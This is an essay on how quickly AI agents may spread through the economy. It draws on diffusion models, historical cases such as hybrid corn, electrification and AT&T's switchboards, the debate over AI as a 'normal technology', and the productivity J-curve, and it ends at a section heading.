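# How fast AI agents will spread: what the economics of technology diffusion predicts

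## How economists explain the spread of a technology

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as files, software and the web. For example, an agent can open a folder of contracts, compare the clauses and put the differences in a spreadsheet, while a chatbot answers a question about a contract. A few companies sell the models behind these agents to almost anyone who will pay, yet most organisations give agents very little of their work, while some give them a large part of it.

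Economists have studied gaps like this since the 1950s. They distinguish adoption, the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology, from diffusion, the spread of adoption and use through an economy or the world. An accounting firm adopts agents when it buys them for its audit staff, and agents diffuse among accounting firms as the share that have done so rises from one in fifty to one in two.

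Figures for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, show how wide the gap is. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared individuals on personal accounts, people in organisations that buy OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's own staff. It counted how many people in each group had recently used Codex. It also measured the models' output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and compared how much came through Codex and how much through ChatGPT, the company's chatbot.

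| Group, June 2026 | Share of active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Users in organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The columns differ so much because breadth and intensity of use are different things. Breadth is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and intensity is how much each of them uses it. Fewer than one individual user in a hundred touches Codex, but those few draw at least some twenty times as much text from it as the average user draws from ChatGPT. (Agents get through a lot of tokens on long tasks, so the token share probably overstates how much valuable work has moved.)

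Johnston and colleagues reason that if capability alone determined use, people would use the same model in much the same way wherever it was available. They don't, so their surroundings must matter too, including access to the right files, what managers expect and who checks the results. But the comparison can't separate these factors from price or expertise, because OpenAI's staff work without usage limits and know the models unusually well. A comparison among paying customers comes closer to isolating them. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the heaviest-using tenth of corporate customers produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user in June 2026 as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. Some gap was inevitable because OpenAI ranks the firms by the same quantity it compares, but ranking them this way would not by itself make the gap triple.

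### What a technology needs beside it

Economists use the term "complements" for the other things a technology needs to produce a benefit. An agent that handles customer refunds needs a connection to the payment system, a written refund policy, permission to issue refunds up to a set limit, and a person who reviews unusual cases. Without these, even a very capable agent may save nobody any time.

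Complements matter most for a general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in 1995 as one that has many uses across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity and computing are the usual examples. The last condition creates a feedback loop. Cheaper computing made it worthwhile for banks to build cash machines, and computer sales to banks and others helped pay for better computers. Agents plausibly qualify, since OpenAI's customers already use them in law, recruiting and sales as well as engineering, and the models keep improving. But the loop can start slowly. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg model an economy in which each new general-purpose technology sets off investment in complements and has its main effect only once enough of them exist.

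A firm can buy some complements but has to invent others for itself, work that Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call co-invention. Their example is the move from mainframes, the central computers that ran payrolls and bank accounts, to client/server systems, in which desktop computers share the work with networked servers. By the late 1980s engineers had prototypes and expected a fairly quick changeover. Mainframe sellers' sales, profits and market value soon fell sharply. Yet large organisations switched much more slowly than those losses suggested, and at first they kept adding mainframe capacity, though at a lower rate.

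Bresnahan and Greenstein used surveys covering more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States to test why organisations were slow to adopt a new kind of computer. They found that organisations struggled to reinvent themselves around it, especially where their applications were complex or unique to them, and that off-the-shelf software did little to help. They rejected three popular explanations: that vendors had locked their customers in, that computer departments were obstructing a change that threatened them, and that buyers had misjudged the technology's value. They looked only at big sites with elaborate systems, so the finding applies best to the hardest cases. A small firm with little to rebuild might have moved much faster.

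### Contagion

For most technologies, the share of users follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. The simplest explanation is that a new technology spreads like an infection, with people taking it up after hearing about it from someone who already uses it. The economist Edwin Mansfield proposed this contagion model for industrial technology in 1961, and *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David 2003) sets out its logic.

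Let P be the share of firms that already use the technology. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). Some constant fraction of the newly informed then adopt. New adopters are therefore few at the start, when hardly anyone can spread the word, most numerous when half the firms have adopted, and few again at the end, when hardly anyone is left to hear it. Adding up these increments over time gives the logistic curve, written here in a form that allows for a ceiling below 100%:

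s(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share using the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which use levels off. The speed r sets how steeply the curve climbs. The midpoint t0 is the date at which use reaches half its ceiling and grows fastest. If K is 80%, r is 1 per year and the midpoint falls in year five, use stands at about 10% in year three, 40% in year five and 70% in year seven. With r at 0.5 per year, the climb from 10% to 70% takes eight years instead of four. Early data are a poor guide to where use will end up, because the ceiling barely affects the figures near the bottom of the curve.

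On this account, people are slow to adopt a technology because they lack information about it. A government that wanted faster diffusion would therefore pay for demonstrations and advice.

### Thresholds

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, came to doubt that account while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain on farms in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, so it paid only above a break-even acreage. Farmers with a lot of wheat bought first. Farmers with less could know everything about the machine and still do better without it, and David called them "rational non-adopters". They bought reapers once the machine had become cheaper relative to the wages it saved and Cyrus McCormick had improved his original design.

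In the threshold model, each firm adopts when its own benefit exceeds its own cost, so adoption can be uneven even when every firm is well informed and rational. Suppose connecting an agent to a firm's accounts costs $50,000, and the agent then saves $10 on every invoice. A firm that wants its money back within a year should adopt if it handles more than 5,000 invoices a year. A firm with 20,000 adopts, and a firm with 2,000 is right to wait, even if both managers have seen the same demonstration. If the connection cost falls to $15,000, the threshold drops to 1,500 invoices and the smaller firm adopts too.

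Let F(z) be the share of firms below size z, and z* the break-even size. The share of firms that adopt is 1 − F(z*), which grows as z* falls. David shows that if firm sizes follow a skewed distribution called the log-logistic, and z* falls by a constant percentage each year, adoption again follows an exact logistic curve. But r is now the product of how fast z* falls and how closely firms cluster in size, so we can't tell from r alone how profitable the technology is.

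An S-curve therefore doesn't show which model is at work, and the difference matters for forecasts. If agents spread by contagion, adoption will lead to more adoption as word gets round. If adoption depends on thresholds, it will spread only as agents perform better or become cheaper to use or set up, however many success stories managers read. Both mechanisms can operate at once.

A later version, by David and Olsen, adds firms' expectations. A firm that delays a purchase loses the profit it would have made in the meantime, but it saves the interest on the purchase price and avoids owning something that is about to get cheaper. Rapid progress can therefore slow adoption. The effect is weaker for agents because most firms rent them, but stronger for custom software and staff training that next year's model might make unnecessary.

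### Hybrid corn

In the founding study of this field, Zvi Griliches, then a young economist at the University of Chicago, asked why farmers in Iowa adopted hybrid corn earlier and faster than farmers in Alabama. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing selected inbred lines, came on the market in the early 1930s and yielded about 15 to 20% more than the ordinary varieties it replaced.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the adoption figures for each state and for smaller crop-reporting districts. This summarized the data for each area in three numbers: when the spread began, how fast it went and where it stopped. He found that profit explained a good part of the differences between areas in all three. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, presents the results for general readers.

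Zvi Griliches dated the start of hybrid corn's spread in each area from the year in which hybrids covered 10% of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Suppliers, rather than farmers, caused the South's delay. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Until then, seed companies had focused first on the districts with the densest market for corn seed, and most of the South's public research stations had contributed little.

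The speed of the spread depended on the farmers, who switched faster where hybrids added more bushels per acre and where farms had more acres in corn. These farmers had more to gain, and a big difference takes fewer seasons to notice. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so they added the most bushels where yields were already high. A 15% increase adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50 and 3 to an acre that yields 20.

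The ceiling on adoption also varied by region. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas they had levelled off at 30 to 60%. Harvests there were so poor and erratic that the seed was profitable only on the better land or under irrigation. Adoption in these areas had therefore reached a lower ceiling, rather than being at an early stage of the curve Iowa had followed.

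Rural sociologists, who had interviewed farmers about their reasons, thought profit alone was not enough to explain adoption and pointed to habit, beliefs and social ties. Griliches agreed that these factors help explain which individuals adopt first, but thought they mostly cancelled out across whole regions. He also acknowledged that poor farmers tended to have poor corn land, so either could explain slow uptake. His best evidence that the land mattered came from the western fringe of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but still adopted hybrid corn slowly.

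David raises a different objection, which is that profit depended on the farm as well as the seed. To get the full benefit, a farmer needed fertiliser, more water, weed control and enough credit to survive a bad harvest. Farms differed in all of these, so hybrid seed was worth more to some than to others. The case that economists had treated as one of spreading information therefore involved thresholds too. David also points out that a single curve for the whole United States would have risen far more slowly than the curve for any one state, so anyone who used it to estimate the seed's profitability would have put it too low. A world average for the use of AI agents could understate their profitability in the same way. The curve also does not explain what causes adoption, because, as Griliches noted when he looked back on the study, it treats time as given from outside.

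### Spread inside a firm

Most farmers who tried hybrid seed corn began with a small part of their land and expanded over several seasons. Hardly any planted all their corn with it the first time. Mansfield found a similar pattern in industry and treated this spread within firms as a separate process from the spread between them.

Mansfield's clearest case is the replacement of steam locomotives by diesels. It took about fifteen years for all the major American railroads to begin using diesels. In *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, Mansfield (1965) measured how long diesels took to grow from 10% to 90% of the locomotives at each of thirty randomly chosen railroads. The average was nine years. Six railroads took only three or four years and three took fourteen or more, although much the same machines were available to all of them.

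Railroads also converted to diesels faster if they expected a higher return, had more ready money, or had started late, perhaps because late starters knew more about what they were buying. Together with size, these factors accounted for about 70% of the variation in how fast railroads converted. Larger firms tended to start using a new technique sooner, but smaller railroads seem to have converted faster once they started, although that estimate is imprecise. Economists still disagree about why diesels spread so slowly. The usual explanation is that firms can sensibly keep old equipment if they have already invested money and skills in it. Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald, in *Competitive Diffusion*, argue instead that firms find it costly to learn what their rivals already know.

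The distinction between the two processes is, if anything, sharper for agents. A firm can adopt an agent in an afternoon by paying for a few accounts, and then take years to move its work over. A survey that measures only whether firms use AI will count the adoption but not how much of the work has moved.

People who forecast the spread of AI agents can accept nearly all of this and still disagree by decades, because they disagree about which complements agents need and how fast firms can build them. Little and Triest report that Jovanovic suggested in 1995 that the work each firm does to learn a new technology and fit it into its operations generally takes a larger share of national income than innovation itself. If firms have to rebuild their operations for agents as factories did for electric motors, they will be spending on that work for decades. They may already be spending on training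 and redesigned processes, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment. But an agent can also read a firm's documents and write the software that connects its systems. If agents can do most of the work of fitting themselves into a firm's operations, that work might take only a few years.

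## The case that agents will take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They call AI a "normal technology", as they do electricity and the internet, so they expect it to change most work eventually, but not soon after the models become capable of it. Their forecast is about economic effects, not how many people have tried a product. If most office workers used an agent now and then but their firms otherwise ran as before, that would fit their forecast.

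### From a better model to a changed firm

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into four stages, each with its own pace. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models that agents run on. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption comes next, and then diffusion, which often requires organisations, laws and habits to change. Narayanan's World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, listed ways to measure each stage and obstacles that slow it.

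| Stage | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks, the standard tests of models | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | Trials of whether a product helps people at work | Products are less reliable than the models' abilities suggest, and fitting them to a real job takes effort |
| Adoption | Surveys of users | People need time to learn, and they worry about safety |
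| Diffusion | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle car claims. The model may do very well on reasoning tests, but the insurer needs an agent that gets ordinary claims right nearly every time. If a claim takes twenty steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will finish only about two-thirds of claims without an error, assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. A paper they wrote with others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), urges developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged.

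The insurer also has to teach the agent how its claims department works in practice. Experienced staff know which garages pad their bills and which complaints a manager will want to see, and nobody has written most of this down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have to learn such tacit knowledge on the job, sector by sector, and for complex tasks organisation by organisation. A rival insurer would have to repeat much of this work. The two could learn faster by pooling their records, but they may not want to, and privacy rules may forbid it.

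Learning on the job is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero program became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also learned by practising, but they took more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads, where safety concerns limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

Better models would shorten some of this work, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they would shorten most of it, because many of the limits lie outside the models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation and other constraints keep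 the slow steps slow. If a building permit takes 100 days and drafting the application takes five of them, an agent that drafts it instantly shortens the wait by 5%, and a better agent can't shorten it further.

News about models should therefore hardly affect the forecast. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to treat that as evidence for their view, and said that a breakthrough the next day would not be evidence against it either. Their position is consistent, but they have not estimated how long each limit lasts, so their forecast of "decades" rests on what happened with earlier technologies. And if agents could do much of the outside work themselves, for instance by interviewing the claims staff and writing the missing manual, the limits would depend on the models.

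### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

At first they attributed the widespread feeling that AI is spreading quickly to a cognitive bias, but by September 2025 they thought it had a real cause. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and everyone has to decide whether to use it, whereas people came to the internet gradually as computers got cheaper and connections got faster. They concluded that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though they still dispute that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did.

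To show that availability is not enough, they point to the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. That rise helps their case less, because it came from a change in the product and did not require users to spend years changing their habits.

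According to the same guide, AI that improves itself would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside bottlenecks to remain.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument about diffusion, without changing it, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that before a new capability affects the economy, someone has to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. They noted that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs, because economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in work that had looked easy to automate. Those figures are weak evidence that agents will take decades to spread, because an S-curve looks flat near the start whether it will take five years or fifty.

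Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their assessment of agents more than their forecast of how fast agents will spread. After Google announced that a team of agents had written an operating system for $916, they and three colleagues criticised the company for withholding the code, the logs and a prompt that ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal can attack someone with AI without first reorganising a company.

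Even some opponents of this view accept that diffusion is slow. *AI is not normal technology* agrees that it is, especially where safety is at stake, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

### How factories electrified

The main precedent for this view is the electric motor. Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, used it to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) David pointed out that 1990 was about as long after the first microprocessors as 1900 was after the first central power stations, which opened in the early 1880s.

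In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' reports of the time to reconstruct what happened in the factories. A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

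The first factory to run its machinery on electric power probably did so in 1883. For some years, owners who switched to electricity replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, electric motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced and turned the same shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers considered this a full use of electricity, which they saw as a convenient way to bring power from a distant river to the mill.

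In the 1890s some owners moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. One workshop could now run at night without turning every shaft in the plant, and owners could add wings that would have been hard to reach with belts from the main building.

Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, run cranes overhead, and build single-storey factories with lighter walls and roofs. A few manufacturers used unit drive before 1900, but it became the most common arrangement only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show that the benefits came much later than the motors.

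| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electricity's share of factory power rose from almost nothing to more than half, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year and output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72% and output per unit of capital by 52%.

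David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions. David had earlier estimated that the growth in electric motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration.

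How slow electrification looks depends on the starting date. The surge in productivity came about forty years after the first power stations and about twenty years after 1899, when motors were still rare in factories.

### Why it took so long

Some of the delay was technical. In 1891 electricity was usually cheaper for small users, but large factories could still get power for less from their own steam engines. Utilities gradually won these factories over with steam turbines and larger networks, and electricity rates began to fall substantially in real terms only around 1914. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and manufacturers took decades to redesign them around motors. The simplest and cheapest motors also ran at a fixed speed, which made them unsuitable for machines that had to do many kinds of work.

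David and Wright argue that factories electrified slowly before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace steam-era plants that still worked. Many owners added motors and kept the old belts and engines as idle capacity, which helps explain why output per unit of capital fell while electricity was spreading.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the organisational part, which was finding out what motors were good for. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs. By contrast, F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. He was summarising the experience of early users, who tend to be enthusiasts, so a typical factory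 probably gained less.

These gains required architects and engineers to work out good layouts one site at a time, and as late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought it hard to say in general whether machines should have their own motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison power company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them for free. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as a sign that AI companies have noticed how much work adoption requires.

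Cheap power and good layouts only partly explain the productivity gains of the 1920s. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. David and Wright argue that higher wages pushed firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, just as the new factories made experienced workers more valuable. The forty years therefore include waiting for cheap electricity, for old plants to wear out and for the labour market to change, so they are not a measure of how long organisations take to learn.

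### Cotton mills in France

French cotton spinning isolates the learning a little better, because French entrepreneurs took up machines that British inventors had already developed in the eighteenth century. French workers had spun cotton at home, but the new machines required factories, with a source of power and workers who turned up on time.

In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2024) used records of French plants from around 1800 and around 1840 to compare cotton spinning with paper-making and metallurgy. All three industries gained new techniques, but paper-making and metallurgy already organized work in plants. Early cotton mills differed enormously in productivity. By about 1840 the least productive had disappeared, which accounted for much of the industry's productivity growth. The other two industries saw no similar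 disappearance of their least productive plants. The researchers conclude that mill owners had to learn how to run a factory by trial and error, and that newcomers then adopted what worked.

The comparison with paper and metallurgy makes this stronger evidence than a single slow case. Many mills never learned at all, and better ones took their place. If agents follow that pattern, much of the reorganisation will have to wait for new firms to start and grow. However, Napoleon's blockade kept British yarn out of France for part of the period, which may have allowed badly run mills to open. Some of them may then have closed because peace brought back foreign competition.

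### AT&T's switchboards

AT&T had the same difficulty within a single company, despite having the technology, plenty of money and an obvious reason to act. It was the largest firm in the United States for much of the twentieth century, and telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, at one time made up more than half of its workforce. The first automatic exchange opened in Indiana in 1892, but AT&T did not start installing automatic exchanges until 1919. It had mechanised more than half of its network by 1940 and finished in the late 1970s.

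In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) attribute AT&T's delay in replacing telephone operators partly to how the rest of the business had been built around them. Dialling required new telephones, new numbers and new ways of billing, and customers had to be willing to do part of the operator's job. AT&T had to adapt both its business and the equipment to make them work together.

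The other obstacle was cost, which depended on the size of the exchange. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which comes to 4,950 for 100 subscribers and about 50 million for 10,000, so manual switching became unwieldy in cities long before it did in small towns. AT&T automated its large markets first and reached smaller ones as equipment became cheaper and the markets grew. David's threshold model of farms applies to exchanges too, and AT&T may well have been right to keep operators in some small towns into the 1950s. AT&T was also a regulated near-monopoly, and it would probably have automated faster if it could have lost customers to a quicker rival.

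### Software needs no new buildings

An obvious objection is that all three cases involved heavy equipment, whereas a firm that already has computers can start using agents over the internet without any new construction.

David (2000) replies in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that buildings were only part of what had to change. He says a new general-purpose technology also needs, among other things, new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits of mind, and that putting them all in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". He thinks enthusiasts underestimate how long this takes because of "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, meaning that they see the distant future more clearly than the obstacles just ahead.

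The best support for this reply is the move from mainframes to client/server computing that Bresnahan and Greenstein studied, which was slow even though it required no new factories. David also pointed out in 1990 that information structures don't wear out. A factory eventually decays, and its owner has to decide what to build next, but an approval procedure or a filing system can last indefinitely, so a firm that depends on one may put off that decision for longer.

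But the reply shows only that some slow work remains, not that it would take as long without the buildings. David and Wright themselves attribute much of the slow electrification of factories to serviceable old plants, and most offices have nothing comparable to write off. Mistakes are also easier to reverse in software. A manufacturer who chose a bad layout in 1905 might have had to keep it for twenty years, whereas an insurer can try an agent on one type of claim for a month and go back to the old procedure if the results are worse. So the physical causes of the forty-year delay probably don't apply to agents. The organisational causes may, but nobody has measured how much of the delay they account for.

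### Whether historians chose the slow cases

David looked for a precedent because the benefits of computers seemed late, and he found a technology whose benefits had also come late. Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because it took so long to automate. Choosing cases this way will make technologies appear to spread slowly, whether or not most do.

Adoption is sometimes faster. Some of the railroads Mansfield studied switched to diesels within a few years. Some technologies also fit into existing ways of working. Devine notes that when manufacturers replaced water wheels with steam engines, they did not have to change their factories or rearrange their machines nearly as much as electricity later required.

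Economists rarely study technologies that hardly anyone adopted. Leaving these out biases the historical record in the other direction, making adoption look faster than it was.

A fair test would sort technologies by how much they required their users to reorganise before looking at how long they took to spread. The French study comes closest, since it compares three industries in the same country and period, and the one that had to reorganise did follow a different path. This supports the view that if firms have to reorganise their work to benefit from agents, the full economic effect could well take decades. But we cannot infer from the history of motors, mills and switchboards how much reorganisation agents will require.

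## The case that a slow start hides investment

Reorganising a firm takes staff time, and official statistics mostly count that time as a cost that produces nothing. If an insurer moves ten people from settling claims to redesigning the claims department around agents, it pays the same wages and settles fewer claims, so its measured productivity falls. This happens whether the redesign turns out to be valuable or a waste of money. Some economists therefore argue that a productivity surge would begin with disappointing figures.

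People who make this case agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that firms must do a lot of costly work before a new technology pays off. But they think weak statistics don't show that a technology is spreading slowly, because many firms may already be doing that work.

### Solow's remark

The argument grew out of a puzzle about computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

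The simplest explanation that Triplett (1999) assessed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* was that computers made up only a small part of the country's capital. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a lecture on his work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, puts them at about 5% of American non-residential equipment in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. At that share, even very good computers could not have done much for national productivity.

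Then productivity growth picked up. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) cites estimates that American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. That increase would shorten the time output per hour takes to double from about 54 years to about 32. Much of the growth came from industries that made information technology (IT) or used a lot of it, such as wholesale and retail trade.

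Economists disagreed about how much computers raised productivity. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to the great inventions of the past. John Fernald and Shanthi Ramnath thought computers did raise productivity, but in industries where firms reorganised production to take advantage of them, as Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues recount in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026).

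### Why measured productivity is first too low and then too high

In an earlier chapter, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that optimism about a technology and poor productivity figures can both be justified, because the optimists are looking ahead and the figures measure the past. They turned this argument into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the article on which Syverson's lecture was based.

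The model concerns intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, training and know-how. Firms have to build this capital before they can use it. While they build it, statisticians count the workers and money that go in but miss most of the asset that comes out, so measured productivity is too low. Later, when the asset helps produce ordinary goods and services, statisticians count those goods and services but not the asset used to make them, so measured productivity is too high. Measured productivity therefore first falls below its trend and later rises above it, a pattern called the productivity J-curve.

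The standard calculation, which Solow himself devised, starts with the growth of output and subtracts the part that growth in capital and labour can explain:

g(A) = g(Y) − s_K g(K) − s_L g(L)

Here g(X) is the yearly growth rate of any quantity X. Y is measured output, K is the capital that statisticians count, and L is labour. The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and to workers. The remainder, g(A), is the measured growth of total factor productivity.

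Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson add the missing items. Let I be the amount of new intangible capital that firms build in a year and φ the value of each unit, so that total output is Y + φI. Let η be the share of this total that consists of intangible investment. They assume that the stock of intangible capital grows as fast as counted capital, and that statisticians credit all income not paid to workers to the capital they can see. The true growth of productivity, g(A*), is then

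g(A*) = (1 − η) g(A) + η [g(I) − g(K)]

Suppose intangible investment is 5% of total output, measured productivity grows by 1% a year and measured capital grows by 3%. If intangible investment is growing by 15% a year, true productivity growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (15% − 3%), or 1.55%, so the measured figure is too low. If intangible investment later stops growing, true productivity growth is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × (0% − 3%), or 0.8%, so the measured figure is too high.

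The size of the error therefore depends on both the amount of intangible investment and how fast it is growing. Syverson estimates that each dollar of research and development (R&D) capital is accompanied by about a dollar of uncounted intangible capital. The correction to productivity growth is still small, because American firms have invested in R&D at a stable rate for decades, so each year's uncounted output roughly offsets the uncounted input from earlier years.

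### A firm that redesigns its work

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign how the firm works instead, and each builds one unit of intangible capital a year. After two years, the firm has 20 units of this capital, which then return 20% a year, or four extra units of output annually.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
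|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on ordinary production | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 104 |
| Intangible capital built that year | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% and then jumps by nearly 16%, from 0.90 to 1.04. In the first two years the workers produce as much as before, but a tenth of their output is of a kind that nobody counts. From the third year the firm does produce more, but only because it has an extra 20 units of capital. Its efficiency is the same throughout once those 20 units are counted as an input.

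The firm gives up 20 units of output to gain four a year, so it needs five years to break even. If a better agent made the redesign obsolete after three years, the firm would have recovered only 12 of the 20 units, and it would have been wiser to wait.

National figures depend on how many firms are at each stage. If an economy consists entirely of firms like this one and 5% of them start the redesign each year, measured output falls by 0.5% in the first year and 1% in the second, then climbs slowly and returns to its starting level in the seventh. If 25% start each year, measured output falls by 5% in the second year but is above its starting level by the fifth. Faster diffusion therefore makes the early figures worse. Real economies also grow for other reasons, so a small dip would probably appear as a few years of disappointing growth rather than a fall in output.

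### How large the error was for computers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017, after adjusting for the intangible capital that went with computer hardware and software. Most of the difference comes from software. The total difference is large, but Syverson notes that the hardware part built up over almost fifty years, and over that period 15.9% comes to about 0.3 percentage points a year.

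Nobody can observe most of this capital directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from the stock market. If a firm with an extra $1 million of computers is worth $10 million more than an otherwise similar firm, investors seem to believe it owns about $9 million of something else, such as better processes and trained staff. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4, so anything from roughly $4 to $20 fits the data. Syverson's main calculation uses $10.

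The choice matters because each dollar of computers implies $9 of intangible capital at $10, but only $1 at $2, the lowest value Syverson tried. Firms with many computers may also be worth more because they have strong brands, little competition or investors who are too enthusiastic about technology. There is good evidence that some capital goes uncounted, but the 15.9% is a rough estimate.

Syverson thinks the investment phase has ended for hardware. The capital that firms built around it is now in use, and official figures have lately overstated productivity growth as a result. He is less sure about software, although businesses have been buying it for decades. One reason may be that software keeps changing, so firms begin new projects before they have finished benefiting from the old ones. Agents are also changing quickly, and if firms must redesign their work with each new generation,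 a long series of overlapping investments could delay the visible gains.

Uncounted investment does not explain every productivity slowdown. Productivity growth slowed again after 2004 in most rich countries, but Syverson finds that for the United States, correcting for intangible capital makes the slowdown larger, at least through 2018. A measurement error that stays the same size from year to year does not affect growth rates. To explain the slowdown, the error would have had to grow at about the right time and in the right direction, and it did not.

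### Did computers pay off only with reorganisation?

The J-curve argument assumes that firms need intangible capital to benefit from a new technology. The best evidence for this comes from studies that compared computer users with one another.

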